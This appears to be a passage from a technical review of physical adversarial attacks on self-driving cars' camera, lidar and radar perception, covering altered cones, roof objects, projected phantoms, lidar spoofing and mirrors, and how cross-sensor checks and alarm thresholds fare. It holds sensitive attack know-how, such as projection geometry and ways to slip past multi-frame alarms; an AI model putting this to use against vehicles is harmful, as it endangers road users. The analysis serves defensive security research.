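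The other kind of defense retrains a network on altered objects. Cao and colleagues could do this only for YOLO v3, because Baidu hadn't released Apollo's training data. Adding altered benches to the training data reduced the attack's success to 69%. A version of adversarial training, which generates new attacks as the network learns, reduced it only to 95%. The researchers suspect the attacks used in training were too weak, because they had limited each attack to two optimization steps to save time.

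Even 66% is probably optimistic for the defender, because the attack was not adapted to the smoothing. An attacker who expected median smoothing could include it in the optimization, and the researchers note that attackers have bypassed all of these input-processing methods in other settings.

For the longer term, Cao and colleagues propose, but did not test, adding cameras and lidars at different positions on the car, or adding radar. With more viewpoints, the shape would have to work from more angles at once, so a successful one should be harder to find. The proposal is realistic, since Waymo's robotaxis already carry several cameras, lidars and radars. But an attacker who knows the sensor layout can add the extra views to the average in the formula. Shape can also change radar data, and Cao and colleagues concede that radar would not fundamentally defeat the attack.

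Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, suggest looking for the object's lidar shadow instead. A solid object blocks the lidar's beams and leaves an empty region behind it, even if the detection network misses the object. The paper illustrates this with a point cloud from MSF-ADV. Their program searches the area ahead for such shadows, traces them back to the points that caused them, and reports any obstacle missing from the car's list of objects. This reverses Shadow-Catcher, which starts with a reported object and checks for a shadow.

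The program matched 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects in KITTI to their shadows. False positives made up 11.9% of its results, though Hau and colleagues attribute these to real objects without labels, such as road dividers and traffic lights. Its estimates of the distance to an obstacle were off by an average of 1.8 meters.

They simulated hiding attacks by deleting objects from the list of labels and did not test the printed object. KITTI's labels mostly cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the 98.4% may not apply to a cone half a meter wide. The program also took 36.5 seconds per scene, far too slow for driving. Still, the approach is promising because changing the object's surface by a few centimeters barely alters its shadow. Hiding the shadow would require a much larger change to the object or a second attack on the lidar.

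### Later tests on other networks

Later physical tests support the lidar part of the result. In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report an average attack success rate of 71.4% for real objects over a 12-meter range of distances. They targeted only lidar networks and describe fooling them in the physical world as "still challenging".

Results in this field are hard to compare. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that few studies share their code or test setups, and that differences in hardware make comparison harder still. The paper's own physical test was small, with a printed object on a small car, and again used only lidar. MSF-ADV is easier to reproduce than most because Cao and colleagues have published their code, so others can repeat the digital experiments.

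In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating MSF-ADV on newer networks. They adapted it as a baseline for their own attack, which can alter an object's shape, color or both. They inserted a digital cone into nuScenes recordings and tested two camera–lidar fusion networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, and the camera-only BEVFormer. They counted an attack as successful if the network's confidence in a cone near the correct position fell below 0.3.

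| Network | MSF-ADV, adapted | AdvMTO, shape only | AdvMTO, color only | AdvMTO, shape and color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 3.0% | 60.2% | 22.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepInteraction | 72.5% | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |
| BEVFormer | 41.9% | – | 85.5% | – |

The adapted MSF-ADV succeeded against BEVFusion in only 5 of 166 placements. Changes in shape can still fool BEVFusion, since AdvMTO's shape changes alone succeeded in 60% of cases. The adaptation also differed from the original in ways that could have made it weaker or stronger. Cui and colleagues used one shape per network for all scenes, which is harder than designing one for each scene, and they updated it only 133 times. But they let each vertex move up to 20 centimeters along each axis, ten times the original limit.

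The original method was also sensitive to its settings. When Cao and colleagues changed some of them by a factor of ten, the success rate over 20 scenes fell from 100% to between 45% and 75%. A re-implementation can therefore do badly because of poor tuning. The BEVFusion result is evidence that the original success rates don't automatically carry over to new networks, but it is weaker evidence that those networks are safe.

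The AdvMTO results also apply only to selected placements. Of 450 candidates in the test recordings, Cui and colleagues kept the 181 in which all three networks detected their unaltered cone. In the other 269, at least one network missed the cone without any attack, either because cones are hard to detect or because the digital cone looked unrealistic.

They also tested how much each sensor contributed by giving the fusion networks altered data from one sensor and unaltered data from the other. For DeepInteraction, the altered camera images alone hid the cone in all 181 placements, while the altered lidar data alone hid it in 51. BEVFusion relied more on lidar. The altered images alone hid the cone in 44 of 180 placements, and the altered lidar data alone hid it in 116.

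A fusion network can therefore miss an altered object mainly because of one sensor's data. A separate network that uses only the other sensor might still detect the object, which would give an output-level check a mismatch to detect. Cui and colleagues did not run such a check, and they leave tests with printed objects and real sensors to future work.

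## Deciding what adversarial objects prove about forged agreement

The altered cone hides only itself. Other researchers have designed objects that hide a car or a person, and some have built them and tested them with real sensors. Their results show that one attacker can make perception software fail on two or three sensors at once. They don't establish whether the attacker has forged agreement between the sensors, because the sensors may have recorded the scene correctly.

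### Objects that hide a car or a person

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, by Tu, Li and colleagues, describes a textured object designed to sit on a car's roof. Tu and colleagues optimized its shape and colors together and inserted it digitally into scenes from KITTI and from XENITH, a larger set of drives in North American cities. They used the same object on every car in a dataset, so an attacker wouldn't need recordings of a particular road. They attacked MMF, a network that fuses image and lidar features.

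In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues tried a similar roof object on Frustum PointNet and EPNet, two of the fusion networks that Hallyburton and colleagues attacked with false lidar points. Their object was also purely digital.

For *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) built their adversarial objects from small boards with a printed pattern and a metal surface. The pattern misleads the camera network, the metal reflects radar waves away from the receiver, and the boards' positions disturb the lidar network. In one test, drones held two boards near a sedan while a test vehicle with a camera, radar and lidar drove toward it. In a second test, the researchers mounted the boards on the sedan, disguised as advertising.

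In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues attacked an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, which records heat from surfaces. They attached white insulating patches to a person's clothing and optimized only the patches' outline, because both cameras record it. An extended version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), added tests on a car.

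| Study | Sensors | Built? | Result of the attack | Comparison without the optimized design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, roof object | Camera, lidar | No | Hid 33% of cars in KITTI and 43% in XENITH | A random object hid 6% and 5% |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues, roof object | Camera, lidar | No | Hid 56% of cars from Frustum PointNet and 63% from EPNet | A gray sphere hid 24% and 5% |
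| Zhu and colleagues, boards on drones | Camera, lidar, radar | Yes | All three sensors missed the car in 90% of frames | Each sensor found the car in 97–100% of frames |
| Zhu and colleagues, boards on the car | Camera, lidar, radar | Yes | Camera found the car in 1% of frames, lidar in 6%, radar in none | Each sensor found the car in 92–100% of frames |
| Wei and colleagues, patches on a person | Visible and thermal cameras | Yes | Hid the person in 73.5% of frames from the front and 46.5% from 30 degrees to the side | In digital tests, plain shapes succeeded in 5% of images and optimized ones in 73% |
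| Wei and colleagues, patch on a car | Visible and thermal cameras | Yes | Hid the car in 96.5% of frames at 1 m and 83.5% at 5 m | No plain patch tested |

The roof-object figures overstate how often a detector would miss a car. Both teams counted a car as hidden if no reported box had an intersection over union of at least 0.7 with the true box. A box that is somewhat too large fails that test, even though a planning program would still brake for it. For example, although Frustum PointNet assumes that every frustum contains a car, a plain gray sphere on the roof "hid" 24% of cars from it. The optimized shape and colors added 31 percentage points against Frustum PointNet and 58 against EPNet, where the design accounted for most of the hidden cars.

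These attacks also worked mostly through the camera. When Tu and colleagues optimized the object against the image branch alone, it hid 26% of cars in KITTI and 43% in XENITH. When they optimized it against the lidar branch alone, it hid only 8% and 10%. Abdelfattah and colleagues found the same pattern for EPNet, where a lidar-only attack hid 6% of cars, barely more than the sphere did. A separate lidar network might therefore still have found many of the hidden cars, giving an output-level check a mismatch to detect, but neither team tested this.

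### What the boards left for an output-level check

The board experiment is better evidence, because Zhu and colleagues processed the camera, lidar and radar data separately and counted a success only when all three sensors missed the car. Adding radar made the attack harder. In a simulation on 100 KITTI scenes, an earlier kind of roof object cut the camera's detection rate to 1% and the lidar's to 51%, but the radar still detected every car, so the attack never succeeded. The boards succeeded in 94% of the same scenes.

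The published rates from the drone test also show what an output-level check would have had to work with. The camera network found the car in 7% of frames and the lidar network in 4%, and at least one of them found it in 10%. In roughly 9% of frames, then, exactly one network reported the car. Without the boards, the two networks disagreed in 2% to 4% of frames. The attack did leave some extra mismatch, but almost all of it came too late to be useful:

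- Beyond 15 meters, every sensor missed the car in every frame.
- Between 10 and 15 meters, only the lidar network ever found it, in 5% of frames.
- Between 5 and 10 meters, one network or the other found it in 24% of frames.

An output-level check would have had nothing to flag until the car was within 15 meters, too close to stop from 60 km/h.

The experiment covered only two scenes and one target car, at speeds up to 20 mph (32 km/h). The attackers knew the networks, which were both older designs: YOLO v3 for the camera and PointPillars for the lidar. The researchers fed the perception results into Baidu Apollo's planning software. The planner stopped 8 meters short of the target car when the boards were absent, but hit the car when they were present. Because the planner received finished detections, no other part of a driving system could look for the obstacle in the raw data.

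### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Later physical tests have used other combinations of sensors. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put printed boards on car roofs and filmed them from drones with visible and thermal cameras. Dark colors absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so the printed pattern also produces a heat pattern. The researchers report that the boards worked across different distances, viewing angles and scenes.

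*OBJVanish* (2025) tested objects against lidar alone, in simulation and in the real world. Varying a single object did not produce an attack that worked across different lidar networks, but combinations of several objects were more effective. This is a reason to doubt that one shape will defeat many kinds of vehicle.

Two newer attacks have been tested only digitally. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated patches made of materials that give off different amounts of heat at the same temperature. Cui and colleagues rendered their cone into sensor data, including the earlier lidar sweeps that fusion networks combine with the current one. None of these four studies tested a built object against a camera and a lidar together, so the board experiment and Cao and colleagues' scale model remain the main physical evidence for that pair.

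### Forged data and missed objects

There is a good case that adversarial objects defeat cross-sensor detectors. Zhu and colleagues attacked three sensors at once with boards that they describe as cheap and easy to make, and comparing the networks' outputs doesn't help when every network misses the car. Some authors go further and treat the match between the sensors as the target. *Safety in Embodied AI*, for example, explains the altered cone's success as "exploiting the cross-modal alignment between the two channels".

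That explanation is too strong. Let C(w) and L(w) be the camera and lidar data that a scene w produces. An attacker forges agreement by choosing a false scene w′ and making the car receive C(w′) and L(w′) when the true scene is w. With an adversarial object, the car receives C(w) and L(w), the true records of a road with an odd-looking object on it. What goes wrong is that the two networks, f_c and f_l, both fail to recognize the object:

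f_c(C(w)) = f_l(L(w)) = no object.

An empty road would give the same outputs, but from different data.

The two cases differ in whether another program could find the obstacle in the same data. If the data are accurate and the networks have failed, better software can find it without a new sensor. But no program can recover the obstacle if an attacker has replaced both data streams with those of an empty road.

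Tu and colleagues retrained their network on scenes containing adversarial objects and added a step that filters noise from the image features. The share of cars hidden in XENITH fell from 43% to under 4%, while average precision on clean data fell only from 84.6 to 84.0. This suggests that the sensor data already contained enough information to detect most of the hidden cars. Retraining helped Zhu and colleagues less, cutting their attack's success rate from 94% to 50%. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense may not work against very different objects, but that doesn't affect this conclusion.

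The failures on different sensors also don't have to correspond. In the board attack, the printed pattern had no effect on lidar or radar, the boards' orientation mattered mainly for radar, and the lidar network responded mostly to their position. The boards therefore carry three largely separate attacks. Huang and colleagues design patches that can look uniform to an ordinary camera while forming a high-contrast grid in the thermal image. If both networks miss the target, their outputs agree even though the patch looks completely different in the two images.

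Radar is a partial exception. The metal surface reduces the energy returning from the car to below the radar's detection threshold, so the radar data actually contain less evidence of the car. An object that did the same to camera and lidar at once would come much closer to a forgery, but the boards are too small to do that. Their total area was about a quarter of a square meter, while the rear of a sedan 1.8 meters wide and 1.4 meters high covers about 2.5 square meters. Boards close to the car would leave about 90% of its rear exposed to the lidar.

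A signal-level check doesn't detect the attack either. If an altered cone stands 10 meters away, the lidar measures 10 meters and an accurate depth estimate from the image gives about the same. The sensors agree because both are right. Strong colors might distort the camera's depth estimate and expose the object by accident, but none of these studies measured that.

### Why hiding is easier than creating a phantom

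An empty output has no position, size or label, so two empty outputs always match. Two false objects match only if both networks report them in the same place at the same time, usually with the same label. Suppose an attack produces the desired error in the camera network with probability p and in the lidar network with probability q, independently. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability

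pq,

and a phantom attack with probability

pqm,

where m is the probability that the two false objects match. If p and q are both 0.8 and m is 0.1, hiding works 64% of the time and the phantom 6%. A skilled attacker would try to raise m, which is the extra work that a phantom requires.

Even the simpler goal takes some coordination. Wei and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a patch's outline. When they maximized the sum of its effects on the visible and thermal networks, the optimization concentrated on whichever network was easier to fool, and both networks failed to detect the person in only 51% of images. When they maximized the weaker of the two effects, the share rose to 73%.

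Tu and colleagues optimized their roof object to hide the car and to create phantoms, giving both goals equal weight. It created a phantom in 4% of attempts in KITTI and 12% in XENITH, while a random object did so in 2% and 4%. The optimized object hid cars far more often, but the gap is only suggestive because an attacker interested solely in phantoms might do better. Abdelfattah and colleagues propose training an object to create phantoms but didn't try it.

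The false objects that did appear were often far from the car carrying the roof object. MMF projects image features into 3D, and it can attach features from the roof object to lidar points far behind it that fall on nearby pixels. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since a camera captures its image in an instant while a lidar sweeps continuously. Retraining helped much less here, reducing false objects in XENITH from 12% to 8%. These false objects came from corrupted image features and had no matching false surface in the lidar data. A separate lidar network would probably have reported nothing at those positions, so an output-level check could have raised an alarm.

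A real decoy, such as a roadside mannequin, avoids the matching problem because it has the right shape in both the image and the point cloud. Both networks may report a pedestrian in the same place, but an object really is there and only its label is wrong. A solid object can supply matching evidence only about itself, so it can't make both sensors record a surface in an empty part of the road. *Cross-Modal Phantom* simulated matching phantoms, but with two coordinated channels instead of an object.

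The table pairs each attacker goal with each kind of check. "Tested" means researchers measured the outputs the check would compare. Nobody in these studies ran a mismatch detector, so even the "Tested" cell is partly an inference. The last column covers a detector that looks for lidar returns from any solid obstacle that is missing from the car's list of objects.

| Attacker's goal | Output-level check | Signal-level check | Unexplained-obstacle detector |
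|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real object | Tested: usually no alarm, because both networks report nothing | Reasoned: no alarm, because both sensors measure the true surface | Reasoned: alarm, if enough lidar points rise above the road |
| Create a phantom on an empty road | Reasoned: alarm, unless both networks report matching false objects | Reasoned: alarm if one sensor's data contain a false surface; none if only a network is wrong | Reasoned: no alarm, because the detector looks for missing objects, not extra ones |
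| Make a harmless object look like a hazard | Reasoned: no alarm, because both networks give the same wrong label | Reasoned: no alarm, because the surface is real | Reasoned: no alarm, because the object is already on the list |

### Does the distinction matter to the car?

Someone who thinks adversarial objects do forge agreement can reply that the planning software receives only a list of objects, not the raw data. If two independent networks both report an empty road, the car will drive on, and the lidar's correct recording of the obstacle won't protect the passenger.

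For a car that relies entirely on recognized objects, this reply is right. An evaluator should count every such hit as a failure of the car's defenses and not credit a mismatch detector with any protection against it. But the reply doesn't show that a physical attacker can make false camera and lidar data match. An engineer who concluded that it did might give up on comparing the sensors, even though the comparison may still catch paint, projected light and many laser attacks. Tightening the depth tolerance wouldn't stop the altered cone, because the depths already agree.

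The better fix is to detect obstacles without having to recognize them. A program can estimate the road surface from the lidar points, remove the points on it, and treat any remaining cluster in the car's path as an obstacle. The Autoware car that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested already found obstacles by grouping lidar points.

Simple geometry suggests that this would work against many of the objects described here. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighboring points on an upright surface 20 meters away are about 7 centimeters apart sideways and 14 centimeters apart vertically, so a cube 75 centimeters wide returns about 50 points. Moving the cube's surface by a few centimeters can change how a network classifies this cluster of points, but it hardly changes how many there are. A sedan carrying two small boards would return far more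 points than the cube.

The method gets weaker with distance. If the estimate of the road's slope is wrong by half a degree, a flat road appears to rise by 17 centimeters at 20 meters and by 44 centimeters at 50 meters. The cube would still stand out at 20 meters, but the error could hide a low object at longer range. Spray, steam, tall grass and plastic bags also return lidar points, and a car that braked for all of them would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to ride in. Engineers therefore have to make the system ignore some small or sparse clusters, and an attacker could exploit this with a low or very dark object.

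This kind of unexplained-obstacle detector also gives up the advantage of having two sensors. It uses only lidar, so a laser that removes the object's points defeats it. The camera image might then be the only evidence, and the altered object may already have fooled the camera network. The defense therefore shows that adversarial objects can be detected, but the cross-sensor detector still misses them because the camera and lidar results don't conflict.

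Researchers could test much of this with existing recordings. Cao and colleagues have lidar recordings of their printed cube, and Zhu and colleagues recorded 351 frames with the boards in the air. Running an ordinary point-grouping program on both sets would show how often it finds the obstacle and from how far away. Running it on the matching drives without the attack would give a first estimate of how often it raises false alarms.

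## Judging attacks that use two coordinated devices

Two coordinated devices might make both sensors record a surface in an empty part of the road, which a solid object can't do. One would project an image for the camera to record, and the other would add matching points to the lidar data. If both worked, the camera and lidar networks would detect the same object, which, unlike the altered cone, would exist only in the sensor data. A check that compares the networks' outputs would find two matching boxes.

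The main study of this attack is *Cross-Modal Phantom*, by Khan and Hasan. They propose pairing an infrared laser projector, aimed at a surface such as the road, with a laser or radio device that spoofs the lidar. Their attacker doesn't know the inner workings of the perception network but can estimate the car's calibration. They edited recorded data instead of building either device.

### The simulated phantoms

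Khan and Hasan used cars and pedestrians from KITTI's training scenes to make phantoms, which they inserted into 400 scenes, 20 to 40 meters ahead of the vehicle. Each phantom combined an image patch, scaled for perspective, with a cluster of lidar points at the matching position. An attack succeeded if the network detected the right class at the intended position with a confidence score above 0.5. The scores in the table cover only the accepted phantoms.

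| Result | Car | Pedestrian | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantoms accepted | 176 of 200 | 166 of 200 | 342 of 400 |
| Success rate | 88.0% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Mean score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Median score | 0.79 | 0.56 | – |

Khan and Hasan call the scores alarmingly high, which fits the cars better than the pedestrians. Half of the accepted pedestrians scored 0.56 or less, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.57 would have cut the pedestrians' success rate by at least half.

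The results also cover separate scenes rather than continuous drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that a phantom has to persist over several frames before a car treats it as an obstacle and brakes. An attack that uses two devices needs both to keep working over those frames. If each independently succeeds in 80% of frames, both succeed in only 64%.

### Did the camera image matter?

Khan and Hasan describe their target as an early-fusion network that projects each lidar point into the image, attaches the image features found there, and passes the result to a detection network called PointPillars. But in its standard form, PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) takes only lidar data, so changing the image can't affect its output.

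*PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to add camera data to lidar points. First, an image network gives every pixel a score for each class. The program then finds the pixel that matches each lidar point and appends that pixel's scores to the point. A KITTI point normally has four values, three for position and one for reflection strength. Painting adds four scores, for car, pedestrian, cyclist and background. The lidar network therefore needs a larger input layer and must be trained to use the extra values.

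*Cross-Modal Phantom* doesn't report these steps. It names no image network, describes no retraining, and refers in its results simply to a pre-trained PointPillars model. One illustration shows a phantom pedestrian detected after the false lidar points are added, and the caption attributes the detection to those points. Khan and colleagues ran an earlier, single-scene version of the experiment for their survey. They also call their pre-trained PointPillars a fusion model, but they describe a different kind of fusion, which usually merges features on an overhead grid. Neither account establishes that the model received image features.

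If they didn't, the 85.5% only measures how often a lidar network detects a realistic cluster of points. A high rate would then be unsurprising, because the phantoms came from the dataset that researchers commonly use to train PointPillars, and developers often train such networks on scenes with extra objects pasted in.

Khan and Hasan report results only for the fourth row of this table. They could have settled the question by running the same scenes with only one sensor's data altered.

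| Lidar data | Camera image | What a detection at the phantom's position would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | The network reports false objects there anyway |
| Phantom | Unaltered | The lidar points are enough on their own |
| Unaltered | Phantom | The image is enough on its own |
| Phantom | Phantom in the same place | The two together are enough |
| Phantom | Phantom in a different place | The network accepts the phantom even when the sensors don't match |

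The matching image would have added almost nothing if lidar points alone had fooled the network in 84% of scenes, but it would account for most of the attack's success if they had fooled it in 10%.

A network that uses the image might still accept a phantom car from lidar data alone. On KITTI at medium difficulty, painting raised PointPillars' average precision only from 87.57 to 87.65 for cars, but from 67.84 to 72.41 for pedestrians. Vora and colleagues didn't test images that contradict the lidar data, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that pedestrians would give a more informative test than cars.

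Khan and Hasan also didn't run a mismatch detector. A fusion network may accept a phantom despite a contradiction that a separate check would catch. The 85.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack would defeat a camera–lidar check, even if the image did contribute.

### Pasted pixels and projected light

Khan and colleagues argue that pasting an object into an image is equivalent to projecting one, because both make the camera network report an object with high confidence. That claim about confidence needs testing, but neither study gives a camera-only detection rate.

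Pasting a patch into an image replaces pixels, whereas a projector can only add light. It can't make part of a road darker than it already is, so it can reproduce dark clothing or black tires only by brightening everything around them. Infrared light also can't reproduce the colors in the pasted patches.

Khan and colleagues add that haze and dust weaken and blur the beam, and that too much light saturates the camera and may lower the network's confidence. They also say that automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so an invisible laser would need far more power. But Zimmer and colleagues reported that many carmakers leave these filters out. An evaluator can check whether a particular car's camera has one.

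Spreading a visible image along a road also makes it much dimmer. A pattern on the road would have to cover about 50 square meters to look like an upright figure half a meter wide and 1 meter tall, 25 meters ahead (the geometry is below). A 3,000-lumen projector would add only 60 lux over that area, far less than daylight. The attack would have to happen at night, and headlights and streetlights could still wash out the image.

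The simulated lidar data were simplified as well. Khan and Hasan define the attacked point cloud as all the real points plus the false ones. A solid pedestrian would block some of the laser beams, but the simulated data keep the real points behind the phantom. A lidar-only defense such as CARLO might therefore reject the phantom. A physical spoofer might replace some of those real echoes, which is another reason to test the actual device.

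### Timing, calibration and line of sight

The image and the false points have to reach the perception software in the same processing cycle. Khan and colleagues put the required alignment at roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 83 centimeters in 50 milliseconds, which is small compared with a depth tolerance of 3 meters. For a stationary phantom, the attacker can also leave the light on continuously. Shared timing is therefore less of an obstacle than this requirement suggests. The lidar spoofer still needs timing control to within nanoseconds to place its points. A moving phantom is harder because the image and the points have to move together.

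Disrupting the sensors' timing is much easier than forging agreement between them. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed recorded lidar data by one second, the fusion network BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 meters ahead. But the delay creates a mismatch between camera and lidar, which a detector should be able to catch.

An attacker may need only rough knowledge of the calibration. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimeter error in a sensor's assumed position shifts the image of a point 25 meters away by 4 pixels. A pedestrian 0.6 meters wide spans 24 pixels at that distance, so the image and the lidar cluster would still mostly overlap.

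Line of sight is a stricter requirement. The spoofer's laser needs a clear path to the lidar on the moving car, and the projector needs one to the surface it projects onto. The camera also needs a clear view of that surface, which another vehicle driving over the pattern would block.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues have kept a laser on a lidar moving at 60 km/h, but they didn't have to coordinate it with a projected image. Hallyburton and colleagues placed their spoofer behind a target car, with the laser just visible above it, but the spoofer stayed still. Their frustum attack also shows that an attacker needs the projector only where the road is empty, because a real car in view already gives the camera a car to detect.

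### An image on a flat road

A pattern on the road lies flat, so it can look like an upright object only from a particular viewpoint. Suppose the camera is h = 1.5 meters above the ground, and the attacker wants to imitate an object of height H = 1 meter at distance D = 25 meters. A line from the camera past the top of that object would reach the road at

x = D · h / (h − H) = 25 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 75 meters.

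The pattern must therefore stretch from 25 to 75 meters ahead of the car. To appear equally wide along its whole length, it must also be three times as wide at the far end as at the near end.

Taller objects need much longer patterns. An object as tall as the camera would need an infinitely long one, because a line from the camera past the object's top never reaches the road. PointPillars uses template boxes 1.5 meters high for cars and 1.73 meters high for pedestrians, so an attacker couldn't show either at full height to this camera. For a roof camera 2 meters up, the pedestrian's pattern would have to run from 25 to 185 meters away. A shorter figure might be enough to fool the camera network, and so might an abstract pattern that makes the network report a box larger than the pattern, but Khan and Hasan tested neither.

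The pattern also has to change as the car approaches. After the car advances 5 meters, the phantom should be 20 meters away, and the line past its top reaches the road 60 meters ahead. That is 65 meters from where the car started, so the pattern's far end has to move 10 meters closer to that point. At 60 km/h, the attacker has 0.3 seconds to make this change. The table shows what happens if the image stays fixed on the road.

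| Distance the car has advanced | Distance left to the phantom | Where the far end should be, measured from the start | Apparent height if the image stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 25 m | 75 m | 1.00 m |
| 5 m | 20 m | 65 m | 1.07 m |
| 10 m | 15 m | 55 m | 1.15 m |
| 15 m | 10 m | 45 m | 1.25 m |
| 20 m | 5 m | 35 m | 1.36 m |

Unlike a real object, the fixed image seems to grow taller as the car approaches. After 5 meters, the figure is less than 4 pixels too tall, which a detector could mistake for noise. By the time the error reaches 25%, only 10 meters remain, and the phantom may already have made the car brake. A detector that relies on this cue alone could raise the alarm too late.

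Sideways displacement is easier to detect. If the camera is half a meter to one side of the planned viewpoint, the near end of the pattern shifts by 20 pixels and the far end by 7, so the figure leans by about 18 degrees. An attacker therefore has to predict the car's position within its lane as well as its distance.

The same effect lets stereo cameras expose the pattern in a single frame. For two cameras half a meter apart, the top of the pattern, which is 75 meters away, has a disparity of 7 pixels, but the false lidar points at 25 meters imply 20. Under the 3-pixel rule that Zhang and colleagues used in their 2021 check, everything more than about 23 centimeters up the figure would be inconsistent with the lidar. Redrawing the pattern wouldn't help the attacker, because one flat image can't have the right shape for both cameras. A depth network with only one camera might still be fooled,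 since it relies partly on familiar shapes.

An upright surface removes most of these difficulties. If the attacker projects a pedestrian onto a roadside wall and places the false lidar points just in front of the wall, the two depths nearly match and the image can stay fixed. A depth check would probably miss this phantom. But a suitable surface is rarely in the car's lane, and the car would have to stop for one that was. A roadside phantom might still slow a car if its planning software predicted that the pedestrian would step into the road.

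### No physical demonstration found

No published experiment appears to have used two physical devices to make a camera and a lidar report the same phantom. In the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed, the attacks on both sensors used physical objects. Zhu and colleagues attacked the camera, lidar and radar on a real vehicle, but they used one type of object, and they used it to hide a car, not to create a phantom. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and listed coordinated camera–lidar attacks as a potential threat that researchers have barely explored. They ran small experiments on three other proposed attacks but not on this one.

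Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the cost of synchronized hardware and closed test tracks, and to the range of expertise required, so it doesn't show that the attack is impossible. Researchers have made each half work separately, by projecting deceptive images in low light and by creating a false lidar wall in front of a moving car. Combining them seems most feasible at night against a stationary or slow car, whose viewpoint hardly changes. The 85.5% doesn't estimate how often the combination would work, because Khan and Hasan's simulation assumed that both devices had already succeeded.

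## Setting the alarm threshold and the vehicle's response

An attacker who uses one device to project an image and another to create false lidar points would rarely align the two exactly. The detector can catch this misalignment only if its alarm threshold is low enough. A depth check with a 3-meter tolerance would miss a 2-meter gap between the image and the lidar points. A 1-meter tolerance would catch it, but would also raise false alarms whenever ordinary depth errors exceed a meter. A good threshold is above nearly all benign mismatch and below the smallest mismatch a physical attacker can achieve. If the benign and attack ranges overlap, any threshold will miss some attacks, raise false alarms, or both.

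### How often the sensors disagree without an attack

Camera and lidar object detection networks often disagree. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counted these disagreements for 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes. The share detected only by the camera network was 16.8% for traffic cones, 14.2% for bicycles, 13.7% for pedestrians, 5.3% for cars and 2.9% for trucks. Over all classes, this share peaked at 11.3% between 10 and 30 meters, where a car in town does much of its braking. At those distances, a small object returns few lidar points but still fills enough pixels for the camera network to detect it.

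A laser that removes a pedestrian's lidar points produces the same pattern, a pedestrian that only the camera network reports. Suppose an output-level check raises the alarm at every such case. With ten pedestrians in view and independent errors, the share of attack-free frames that set it off is

1 − (1 − 0.137)¹⁰ ≈ 77%.

These rates come from particular networks and a lidar with only 32 beams, so a newer car should do better. In the study, lidar also outperformed the camera beyond 10 meters, so objects that only lidar detects are presumably common too.

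*Seeing is Deceiving* gives two everyday causes of disagreement between camera and lidar. In low light, a camera can miss an obstacle that the lidar records clearly. A retroreflective road sign can be easy to see in the camera image but return only sparse lidar points.

An engineer can allow for this by setting separate thresholds for different classes, distances and light levels. A lidar object with no match in the image means little on a dark road but a lot in daylight at 8 meters. However, an attacker who knows the settings can wait for the conditions with the loosest threshold.

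### From a rate per frame to alarms per hour

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 600 frames a minute, so even a 5% false positive rate produces 30 false alarms a minute.

The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of false alarms in three given consecutive frames is 0.05³ = 0.000125, which works out to 4.5 such runs an hour. Real errors are not independent, because the wet patch or half-hidden cyclist that triggers a false alarm in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. The table compares independent errors with false alarms that each have an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. It counts every frame that completes the required run.

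| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1,152 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 737 |

With persistent errors, the 1,152 alarms form about 230 separate episodes an hour, still one every 16 seconds. The 80% figure is only an illustration. An evaluator should measure how long false alarms last on continuous drives, because their duration can't be calculated from a rate measured on scattered single frames.

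Waiting for several consecutive detections before responding can also delay or prevent an alarm. If a check has a 70% chance of catching an attack in each frame, independent of the other frames, it has a 34% chance of catching it in all of the first three frames and an 86% chance of catching it in three consecutive frames within one second. An attacker might also avoid the alarm by interrupting the attack every third frame, provided the car's tracking software still accepts the phantom.

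### A mirror beside the road

The mirror attack in *Seeing is Deceiving*, published in 2025, tests how well a threshold can separate an attack from ordinary disagreement. A flat mirror redirects the lidar's own pulses onto a real object, such as the side of the approaching car, and the echoes return by the same route. The sensor assumes a straight path, so it records a point at distance

R = d₁ + d₂,

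where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ the distance from the mirror to the object. With d₁ = 5 meters and d₂ = 6 meters, the phantom appears 11 meters away, behind the mirror. The pulses are genuine, so randomized timing and fingerprinting don't help. The mirrors cost about $60.

The researchers tested the attack on a closed campus site with a car running Autoware and travelling at 8 km/h. The software labelled the object produced by the smallest mirror "unknown". It labelled those produced by larger mirrors "car", with a confidence of 65% and then 74%. With the software driving, the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack, though the researchers give no success rate. In a simulator, three mirror setups each caused the car to make an emergency stop and be hit by the car behind.

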